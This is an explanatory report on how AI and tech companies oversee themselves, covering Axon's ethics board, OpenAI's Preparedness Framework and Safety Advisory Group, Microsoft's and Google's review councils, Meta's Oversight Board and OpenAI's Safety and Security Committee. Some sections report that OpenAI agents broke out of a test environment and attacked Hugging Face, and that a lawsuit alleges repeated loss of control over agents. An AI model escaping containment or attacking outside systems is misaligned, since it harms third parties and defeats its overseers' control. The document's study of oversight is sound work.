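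Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that a fault stopped the trial's matching for a week. Alberta's privacy commissioner had warned that her office had not approved the trial, while the police argued that they only had to submit an assessment. As of April 2026, the police were still expected to report on the results before taking any further action.

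### What the resignations changed

The resignations very likely caused the pause, or at least hastened it. Axon had already heard the members' private pleas and published their unanimous objection without changing course. On 3 June one member, Ryan Calo, told the Associated Press that resignations would not surprise him. Smith said he hoped nobody would resign but was still pressing ahead, and he stopped only when the members left. The wider outcry may also have contributed, since the digital rights group EFF (2022) had urged people to challenge Smith during his public question session on Reddit.

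A mass resignation puts pressure on a company because its own advisers are publicly criticizing it. Axon had presented these people as experts worth listening to, so it could not easily dismiss them as uninformed. The number of resignations added to the pressure. When Alessandro Acquisti declined to join Google's council in 2019, he explained his decision only briefly, and Google could have carried on with the other seven members. Axon lost three quarters of its board at once, and the members who resigned explained their decision together. They could also discuss the drone in detail because Axon had made it public. If Axon had kept developing it quietly, the non-disclosure agreements would have restricted what they could say.

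But members can use this kind of pressure only once. By leaving, they lost the chance to see products that Axon had not yet announced, and the company replaced them with a council that has been less open. It seems doubtful that staying would have given them more influence over the Edmonton trial, since Axon had just ignored all of them on a question they had studied for a year. Staying would also have let Axon keep citing a board that it had stopped consulting.

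Resigning from one company also does little to restrain others. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that eight schools in Florida and Georgia plan to test drones from the startup Campus Guardian Angel. Pilots in Texas would remotely fly the drones to fire pepper balls at a gunman or ram him. Nobody has used the drones in a real school shooting, and safety experts doubt that they would work.

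Calo concluded from his time at Axon that "law needs to be a backstop" when a company's ethics conflict with its profits. But lawmakers may not share the advisers' concerns. The legislatures of Florida and Georgia each approved about $550,000 for the school drones.

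## Internal review councils at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all have internal councils that review products, though the members work for the people whose plans they review. Employees usually hear of such plans much earlier than Axon's ethics board heard about the school drones. Axon told the board only a few days before it told the public.

### How OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works

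OpenAI has published detailed rules for its council, the Safety Advisory Group. It announced the group in December 2023 as part of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for preventing its models from causing severe harm. In *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, Tong reported that the group would review safety reports and send them to executives and the board. Executives would make decisions, which the board could reverse.

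OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps this arrangement. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger.

A review begins when OpenAI plans a deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't cover. This includes every frontier model meant for outside release, some powerful agents used only inside the company, and major changes such as letting outsiders download a model. The group settles doubtful cases. The review then goes as follows:

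1. Staff run automated tests on the model and send the group a Capabilities Report.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.
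4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are internal safety leaders, according to the company's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The chief executive or a delegate appoints them for one-year terms and picks the chair, who has the final say within the group. Company leaders can decide without the group, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster", so it cannot delay a launch unless they choose to wait.

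If the leadership overrules the group, a committee of directors can review the decision and the full board can reverse it. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive material. Employees can also report a suspected breach of the framework, but the framework gives an overruled member of the group no special right to take the case to the directors.

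The group's judgement matters more than it used to. Under the earlier rules, summarised in OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025), the company could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. The current test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI had a decent reason for the change, since it considered its old method of scoring models with safeguards flawed. But a judgement is easier to argue around than a fixed limit, and the executive who wants to launch the model now appoints the people who make that judgement.

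The definition of a covered release is also open to dispute. When security researchers raised concerns about GPT-4.1 in 2025, OpenAI defended itself, according to CyberScoop, by pointing to the framework's focus on deployments that might reach a new threshold. This sensibly saves effort on minor updates, but someone has to judge a model's likely capabilities before they are fully reviewed.

### Astra under the framework

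OpenAI applied these rules to a model called Astra in August 2026. After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion policy written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, rather than waiting for more tests. This is the cautious choice, but it has serious consequences at the Critical level, where the Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

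OpenAI had not published such a standard. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did in the meantime. It required its strictest security for all work involving Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of other tasks stayed paused. OpenAI also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold.

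The slowdown was costly, but work did not stop completely. OpenAI could argue that it had now specified the safeguards the framework required, so work that met them could continue. Outsiders had no published Critical standard to check that argument against. OpenAI's statement of 18 August did not mention the Safety Advisory Group, which may have recommended the slowdown, wanted a longer one, or had little to do with it. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

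Reviews under the framework can also come too late, because models can cause harm during testing. The Safety Advisory Group mostly reviews deployments, and looks at models still in development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest they could cause severe harm at that stage. In July, before the Astra finding, OpenAI agents running on other experimental models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has acknowledged that it had not been monitoring all training and test runs in which models used tools.

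California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These claims are untested in court.

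That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety reviews before each stage of a model's life, which would address the timing problem. It is less clear how involved the Safety Advisory Group will be, since OpenAI said only that the resulting decisions may be reviewed with the group.

### Microsoft's Aether committee and Office of Responsible AI

In 2017 Microsoft set up Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), a committee of its own researchers, engineers and lawyers, to advise senior leaders on difficult questions about AI. In 2019 it added the Office of Responsible AI, a permanent department that writes the company's AI rules and reviews risky projects.

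Under those rules, a product team must report any "sensitive use", meaning one that could affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The office reviews the project and can attach conditions. Harder cases can go to a council led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Microsoft reported more than 900 submissions since 2019 in its 2024 transparency report, and the office was still responsible for these reviews according to the 2025 report.

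Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped lead Aether, said in April 2018 that "significant sales have been cut off" because of the committee's work. He also said Microsoft had made other sales with written limits on how customers could use the technology. He did not name the customers or the amounts, so nobody outside the company could check the claim.

A year later, Smith said Microsoft had refused to supply face recognition to a California police agency that wanted to put it in officers' cars and body cameras and scan everyone they stopped. He said the software had learned mainly from pictures of white men and would lead police to detain innocent women and minorities too often. Reuters reported his remarks, which did not make clear whether Aether had advised on the sale. Smith also said Microsoft had agreed to supply face recognition to an American prison, so the company was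 judging individual uses and had not rejected the technology.

In June 2022, Microsoft announced it would withdraw features of its face analysis software that were meant to infer people's emotions, gender and age. It cited the risk of discrimination and the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are. This is better evidence than Horvitz's remark because customers could see the features disappear, although they were a small part of Microsoft's business.

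### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint council, the Deployment Safety Board, to review powerful models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval.

The episode became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to Kevin Roose of The New York Times. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

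Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied to the newspaper that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft conceded that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Microsoft said the board had approved it later.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to the episode in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway.

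These accounts disagree about how hard OpenAI resisted, but they agree that the test lacked approval, and Microsoft has admitted this. That admission matters more than the size of the test, because approval given after users have tried the product cannot protect those users, and a company that can get approval afterwards has little reason to wait. The board's power also depended on Microsoft's cooperation, since Microsoft already had the model and could connect it to Bing on its own.

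OpenAI's directors may not have heard about the test through official channels either. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an employee stopped a director after a long board meeting and asked whether the director knew about the breach in India. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it in the meeting. If this account is right, the board could not correct the breach because nobody responsible for telling the directors did.

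### Google's reviewers and DeepMind's councils

Google set up a review process in 2018 to apply its AI Principles. A small team called Responsible Innovation handled everyday assessments, a group of senior experts advised on technical and ethical questions, and a council of executives took the hardest cases. By December, Google said it had completed more than 100 reviews. It had also decided not to sell general-purpose face recognition software until it had worked through the policy questions.

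Google's cloud business had its own committee to review customers' projects. Reuters reported in 2021 that a financial company had asked Google for help using AI to decide whom to lend money to. The committee voted unanimously against the project because a system trained on past loans might repeat past discrimination, and Google turned the deal down. This is close to the ideal for an internal council, since its members understood the flaw and heard about the project while it was still easy to refuse.

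Reviewers had less success with Bard, the chatbot that Google launched in March 2023 to compete with ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg, members of the Responsible Innovation team wrote that Bard was not ready and could cause harm, and their director, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

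Gennai's account reasonably describes the procedure, in which reviewers identify risks and executives decide whether to accept them, as at OpenAI. But an executive has an easier decision when the list of risks comes without the recommendation "not ready."

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google formed through a merger in 2023, has two councils of its own. In April 2025 it described the Responsibility and Safety Council as an internal group that checks research, projects and partnerships against the AI Principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the laboratory's responsibility work, co-chaired the council. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, studied the risks of very powerful future systems and recommended safety measures.

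Under DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability can go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" has approved the case for its safety. This requires approval, whereas OpenAI's rule requires only advice. But Google can choose which body counts as appropriate, because the framework names both DeepMind councils and a Google compliance council only as examples of bodies that might review such a model. The Responsibility and Safety Council's other task is to measure projects against principles that Google can also rewrite, as it did that February.

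### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has given much of this work to one person. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, like OpenAI's framework, requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Under the May 2025 version, the Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and deployment decisions, interpreted the policy, and told the directors about any breach that posed a serious risk. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and had to share that decision and the evidence with the directors before going ahead.

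A single officer can act quickly and is clearly accountable for a bad decision, whereas council members can each assume that someone else has reviewed the concerning details. The officer also had more formal authority than OpenAI's group, because the officer approved decisions rather than only advising on them.

But one person may miss something that a colleague from another field would catch. Anthropic's officer from 2024, Jared Kaplan, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he was judging models that his own colleagues had built and that he had reason to want released. The policy dealt with part of this conflict of interest by letting staff report concerns about the officer to a director, but even an honest officer could still be too generous towards his own company's work.

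### When the reviewers' employer disagrees

The documented successes of internal review mostly concern one customer or a minor feature, such as the refused lending project or the emotion detector. The known failures, Bard and the test in India, involved major products that executives were in a hurry to launch. This pattern may partly reflect which cases become public. Companies like to publicise their refusals and failures come out through leaks, but a council that quietly stopped a flagship product would appear in neither group. Companies do sometimes delay important models. OpenAI has said that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, though it is not known whether the Safety Advisory Group prompted that decision.

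Still, the pattern is to be expected when reviewers depend on executives for time as well as for their jobs. Sources cited in Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* said that OpenAI sent out invitations to the May 2024 launch party before the safety team had run its tests, and that the team then had less than a week to run them. A spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the team but denied that OpenAI had cut corners. Even if he was right, a reviewer who found a problem that week would have had to ask colleagues to delay a launch they had already scheduled.

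Internal review can also restrain critics instead of products. In late 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI research team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. They said the paper had not met the standard of Google's internal research review. Gebru set conditions for complying and said she would plan her departure if they were not met. Google ended her employment immediately and called it a resignation, but she said she had been fired. Gebru was a researcher, not a member of a review council, but reviewers elsewhere in the company almost certainly knew what had happened to her.

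Companies can also weaken oversight without dismissing anyone for their opinions. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which helped designers apply the company's principles, had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023 while adding OpenAI's models to its products, according to the newsletter Platformer. Microsoft said it still had the Office of Responsible AI and had increased its spending on responsible AI work. That is a fair reply, but an office that reviews projects does not replace people who work with designers as they make choices. Google broke up its Responsible Innovation team around the start of 2024 and moved most of the staff to its trust and safety department, Wired reported.

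A similar dispute has arisen over the staff who supply evidence to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Under *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI's original 2023 version, a dedicated Preparedness team studied the risks and sent the group regular reports. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

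Both sides agree that senior staff now divide the work by subject. Specialists may well write better reports on their own fields. But the Hugging Face attack combined hacking skill with agents acting outside their instructions, and Constantin argues that no team now has a complete view of the risks. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could still combine the specialists' findings, provided that the specialists tell them about risks that fall between their subjects.

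## Meta's Oversight Board as a model for AI companies

Executives at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI can overrule their own reviewers, but Meta has promised to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. Several of the board's members now want AI companies to copy the arrangement. The board has heard cases since 2020, so it has a long record to judge.

### How Meta built the board

Facebook, which later renamed itself Meta, planned the Oversight Board in 2018 and 2019 amid public anger over its part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar and over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had misused Facebook users' data. A charter sets out the board's powers, bylaws set out its procedures, and Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019) created the irrevocable trust that holds the board's money.

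Facebook used a purpose trust, which holds money for a task, whereas an ordinary trust holds it for named people. Thomas, Duda and Maurer (2019) thought this a creative use of Delaware law. The trust owns a company that hires the board's staff and signs the members' contracts, so nobody on the board works for Meta.

Facebook chose the first four co-chairs, then worked with them to select another 16 members, according to Facebook's *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020). Members now pick their own successors. A committee proposes candidates, the whole board votes, and the trustees make the appointment. Members serve three-year terms, for nine years at most.

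Meta still has some influence because it picks the trustees, who can reject the Oversight Board's candidates and who help approve its budget. The bylaws bar trustees from interfering in the board's rulings. With the trustees' consent, Meta can also rewrite the part of the bylaws that covers its own duties, such as what it must tell the board. Two-thirds of the board's members must agree before Meta can take away any of the board's powers.

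A case about Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, shows the difference between a ruling and a recommendation. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to take down a video of a speech in which he threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended that Meta suspend his accounts. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer on the board, said on the podcast *Scaling Laws* that the members had waited anxiously, because Hun Sen could have expelled Facebook from the country (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026). He also said that Meta has never disobeyed an order to remove a post or leave it up.

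### The altered video of Joe Biden

In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second video of President Biden. The original footage showed him putting an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest and kissing her cheek. Someone had looped it so that he seemed to touch her inappropriately, and the caption called him a paedophile. Another user reported the video and, when Meta left it up, appealed to the board.

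Users have 15 days after Meta's final decision to appeal to the board. A committee of members chooses the cases, looking for those most likely to guide later decisions. A panel of five members then reads a file from Meta containing the post, its history and the company's reasons. They meet in private, and all of them must vote. The full board sees the draft decision and can send the case to a new panel. The board aims to rule within 90 days of announcing a case. One case, about a video, took almost four months, and by the time of the ruling in February 2024 the video was about nine months old.

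The board agreed that the video could stay up. Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said. This video was real footage, edited to show Biden doing something he had not done. The board called the rule incoherent. It recommended that Meta extend the rule to audio and to people's actions, and that Meta label misleading content that broke no other rule instead of removing it.

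The bylaws gave Meta 60 days to respond. On the last day, 5 April 2024, Meta announced that it would label a wider range of AI-made video, audio and images and would stop removing content solely for breaking the old rule. The appeal had no effect on the original video, but it helped change a policy for all of Meta's users.

Meta was already labelling images from its own AI generator when the board ruled. The day after the ruling, it announced plans to label images from other companies' generators, almost certainly too soon for the ruling to have prompted them. Yoshino therefore gives the board too much credit in saying that Meta was not labelling manipulated media until the board pointed this out.

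Cases about AI content have since become common. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a local politician that the company had left up. The board found that the video contained hate speech against refugees.

### The record in numbers

Users sent the board nearly 1.3 million appeals in 2022, and it decided about a dozen cases that year. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the board had issued more than 200 decisions by July 2026.

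Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University who observed the board's creation from inside Facebook, thinks critics are wrong to fault the board for taking so few cases. Many appeals concern plain mistakes that Meta willingly corrects. She has been more surprised by the value of the board's recommendations, and Yoshino agrees that they have had more impact than its rulings.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted 317 recommendations since 2021. It said that 74% of them had been implemented, were in progress, or asked for something Meta reported already doing. The 74% figure is a generous measure of the Board's influence because it includes unfinished work and things Meta says it was doing anyway.

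Meta had responded to 326 Oversight Board recommendations by December 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The report's appendix gives the status of 89. Meta considered 21 of these complete, 49 in progress and 17 long-term, and it planned no further updates on the other two. The appendix omits the rest, presumably because Meta had closed them earlier, so the completion rate over five years is probably higher than these figures suggest.

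### What the board was not told about cross-check

Cross-check was a Meta programme that gave posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before the company removed them. In 2021 the board asked Meta to explain it, and Meta replied that the programme applied to a small number of decisions. That September The Wall Street Journal, citing documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen, reported that it had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming.

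Meta then asked the board for an opinion on the programme, which the board published in December 2022. The board found that cross-check, which Meta had described as a way to protect human rights, was set up more directly to serve the company's business interests. It also found that rule-breaking posts stayed up for more than five days on average while awaiting review. The board made 32 recommendations, and Meta agreed to follow 26 of them at least in part.

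That is a good result for an advisory opinion, but the board learned the programme's size from a newspaper and would not have learned it through its information rights. Meta must give the board certain facts about each post under review. The board can ask for more, but Meta may decline if it decides for itself that the information is not reasonably required, or if it has legal, privacy or safety concerns. The board's questions also arise mainly from individual cases, which makes it hard to investigate a programme that nobody has described to it accurately.

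### The policy change of January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on topics such as immigration and gender identity. He said earlier moderation had led to too much censorship. Meta had not asked the board for an opinion first. The board initially welcomed a new approach to fact-checking, but in April it rebuked Meta for making the changes "hastily", according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*.

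The Oversight Board's charter allows Meta to request advice on its policies but does not require it to, even for a change that affects millions of posts, so Meta had not broken its agreement with the board. Axon, by contrast, had promised to consult its ethics board.

Meta had replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. In November 2025, it asked the Oversight Board for advice on using the system in other countries. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* that the board recommended leaving out, or treating with great caution, countries with repressive governments, armed conflicts or major elections ahead.

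In September 2026, Meta was planning to test the system in 16 Latin American countries, and the board again warned of the risks, according to the German report *Meta: Aufsichtsgremium warnt vor der Abschaffung unabhängiger Faktenchecks* (2026). It is unclear how far the board's advice affected the choice of countries.

In October the board's co-chairs publicly criticised Meta for removing content linked to Brazil's election and to the "No Kings" protests against Donald Trump. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026).

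### Money, members and AI

The trust protects money that Meta has already paid, but the bylaws guaranteed funding for only the first six years and left later payments up to Meta. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years. By April 2026 it was considering ending its support, according to a Platformer report cited in Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. In May the board announced that Meta had provided another $13 million, enough to keep it running through 2028. That is less than half the annual amount Meta had promised, so the board is probably drawing on savings or planning to spend less.

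The rebukes of April 2025 and October 2026 suggest that dependence on Meta's money has not silenced the members. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, one of the board's founding members says that Meta's funding has not compromised the board's independence but would prefer a fund that the whole industry pays into. The board had 20 members in August 2026, half the maximum that Facebook planned in 2020.

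In December 2025 the board said it would pay more attention to Meta's AI tools and products, according to Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*. Meta plans to rely more on AI to enforce its rules. In June 2026, in a pilot case that Meta had referred, the board upheld a ban on an Instagram account but asked Meta to tell users when it uses AI to penalise an account. The case drew more than 750 public comments, and many users complained of automated bans without explanation or appeal, as Punto Informatico's *L'Oversight Board di Meta critica i ban e chiede più trasparenza* reports.

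The board would find it harder to oversee Meta's AI models themselves, because its bylaws cover posts, photos, videos and comments. Meta decides whether to add content from new features.

### The proposals for AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos want frontier developers to set up independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. These bodies would have irrevocable funding and members from around the world, whom the company could remove only for cause. The company would have to obey some rulings and respond publicly to the rest. It would also commit to standards that it could not change for convenience. Yoshino and Lemos compare this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees hold a majority of seats on the company's board. They call the trust innovative but object that its governing agreement is secret and that its trustees serve for only one year.

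Anthropic has published a "constitution" describing the values it wants its Claude models to have. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel, another Oversight Board member, points out that the document gives users no way to appeal if Claude harms them or refuses a legitimate request. She wants users to have explanations, a way to contest such decisions, and an independent body to review them.

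These writers all serve or have served on the board, so they have a stake in its reputation, though they are open about its faults. Klonick is more of an outsider. On the podcast she said that senior people at Meta who had once tried to kill the board had come to value it, partly because it does difficult thinking for the company's policy staff.

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, gives a reason to doubt the whole approach. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argues that lawyers pay too much attention to individual posts. A platform's most important choices are about how its system is designed, such as which posts its software flags and which kinds of error it tolerates. The platform makes those choices before anyone appeals, and reviewing a few posts afterwards reveals little about those choices. Cross-check is a good example. The board's recommendations can address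 system design, which may be why Klonick and Yoshino value the recommendations so highly, but Meta can reject them.

Another worry is that a private board helps a company avoid regulation. Yoshino says he has seen no evidence of this and notes that the European Union's Digital Services Act took effect anyway. His point about Europe is fair, but it cannot show whether the board made American lawmakers less inclined to act.

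### How far the analogy holds

If Meta wrongly removes a post, it can fix the mistake by restoring the post, though the delay can matter a great deal just before an election. An AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo a cyberattack that the model has already helped someone carry out. Once the company has let people download a model, it cannot withdraw it. Models can also do damage before release, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

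An AI company would therefore need a body that acts before anyone appeals. In Just Security, the board's founding member concedes that a purely case-by-case approach is too slow for AI. Even the board's expedited reviews can take up to 30 days, and OpenAI began releasing Astra less than a month after warning about its hacking abilities. Meta also decides what happens to a post during an expedited review, and an AI company with the same right could launch a model before its board had ruled.

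Precedent would also be weaker for an AI company. The board treats its past rulings as highly persuasive in similar cases, and Meta must consider whether it can apply a ruling to identical posts. This works because people repeatedly post the same things. A frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, and the reasons for approving one may not apply to the next, which could have different abilities and safeguards.

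Some disputes about AI do recur. Chatbots often refuse political questions or respond badly to users who mention suicide, and companies close accounts every day. Nossel's proposal suits these cases better than it suits decisions about releases. But a chatbot rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so correcting one answer achieves little. The company would have to change the model's training or instructions, and under Meta's rules the board can only recommend such a change. An AI company that copied those rules would be bound only by rulings on individual cases.

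An AI oversight body would also need evidence that is harder to get. Anyone can watch a seven-second video and compare it with a written policy. To judge whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, members would need unpublished test results, access to the people who ran the tests, and probably experiments of their own. A company that could decide which information was "reasonably required" could make that review worthless. If the body published its full reasoning, attackers might also learn which safeguards fail. It could remove sensitive details, as METR's terms at Anthropic allow, but readers would then be unable to check part of its reasoning.

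Members would also need a standard to apply. The board relies on international human rights law, which Yoshino prefers to ethics because countries have developed it together over decades and no small group of insiders controls it. Douek has argued that this law leaves many hard questions open even for online speech. It offers even less guidance on how much cyberattack risk is acceptable in exchange for a more useful model.

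It may be hard to interest AI companies in any version of the model. Klonick said TikTok and others had considered creating similar boards but felt no need, because their reputations were better than Meta's. Yoshino had approached people he knew at Google, LinkedIn and other companies about joining Meta's board. He thinks they worried about confidentiality and did not want to give a competitor credit. They could also read the board's published opinions for free. He would now have several companies pay for such a body from the start, and would want more than one body so that none became too powerful.

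In August 2026, the month after the attack on Hugging Face, Yoshino predicted that AI companies would not act until they faced a crisis as serious as the one that produced Meta's board. That autumn Anthropic and OpenAI turned to embedded assessors instead of a body with binding powers.

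## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Unlike Meta's Oversight Board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a launch. Its members are directors of the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2025 OpenAI assured the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would keep its power to stop the release of a model, so the company cannot remove it as quietly as it could drop an advisory panel. The committee faced its hardest test in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

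### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, soon after the company began training its next frontier model. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher, had left earlier that month. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products".

The committee had 90 days to examine OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor, the board's chair; Adam D'Angelo; Nicole Seligman; and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees joined them, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. Altman was therefore reviewing safeguards he was responsible for, with help from people who worked for him. He and the employees knew the company well, which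 was useful for a quick review, but they were badly placed to oversee it in the long term.

On 16 September 2024 OpenAI adopted the committee's recommendations, including one to change the committee. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined in June.

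OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would oversee model launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. The wording left it unclear whether the committee could do this alone or needed the support of the other directors, who still included Altman.

### The terms of October 2025

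In December 2024, when its nonprofit controlled the limited liability company that ran the business, OpenAI proposed turning the business into a typical public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would become a separate philanthropic body with no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, negotiated different terms.

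In the final arrangement, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation initially held 26% of the equity, but its special shares let it appoint and remove the company's directors.

The restructuring left the committee under the Foundation's board, while OpenAI Group, a separate corporation with its own directors and executives, develops the models. A committee of one corporation cannot normally give orders to the managers of another, so OpenAI agreed that the two corporations would sign a contract giving the committee a right of approval. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, records this promise and several others.

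| Subject | Operative words of the California memorandum |
|---|---|
| The committee's task | "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" for developing and deploying models |
| Its power over OpenAI Group | "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization" |
| The measures it can require | "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems" |
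| When it can require them | even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release" |
| What OpenAI Group's directors can weigh on safety and security | only the mission; they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" |
| The chair's access to the company's board | "full observation rights to attend all PBC Board and committee meetings" |
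| Changes to the committee's authority | "advance notice to the Attorney General of any material changes" |

The memorandum's wording on risk thresholds lets the committee act on dangers that the safety framework does not cover. Without it, a company could argue that the committee had no grounds to stop a model that had passed every test in the framework.

Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. He can attend the company's board meetings without a vote, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, along with anything else they receive about AI safety and security. Because he is not a director of the company, he owes no duties to its shareholders. Most of his colleagues sit on both boards and have to keep two sets of duties separate.

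Delaware obtained similar terms. Its attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, also said the committee could stop a product's release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year at least two directors, including the committee's chair, would serve only on the Foundation's board. California asked for the same arrangement.

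These agreements protect the committee better than an ordinary board resolution would, but the Foundation's board can still change the committee's authority if it tells the attorneys general first. The California memorandum sets no minimum notice period for such a change, although it requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or control. California could take a dispute over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither party can end the agreement alone.

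The central terms are also hard for outsiders to interpret. The memorandum does not define "safety and security". It refers to "current practice", which OpenAI has never described in detail, and to a contract and a September 2024 board resolution, neither of which OpenAI had published by September 2026. Depending on how broadly one reads these documents, the committee's authority might cover only major launches or extend to vetoing a training run.

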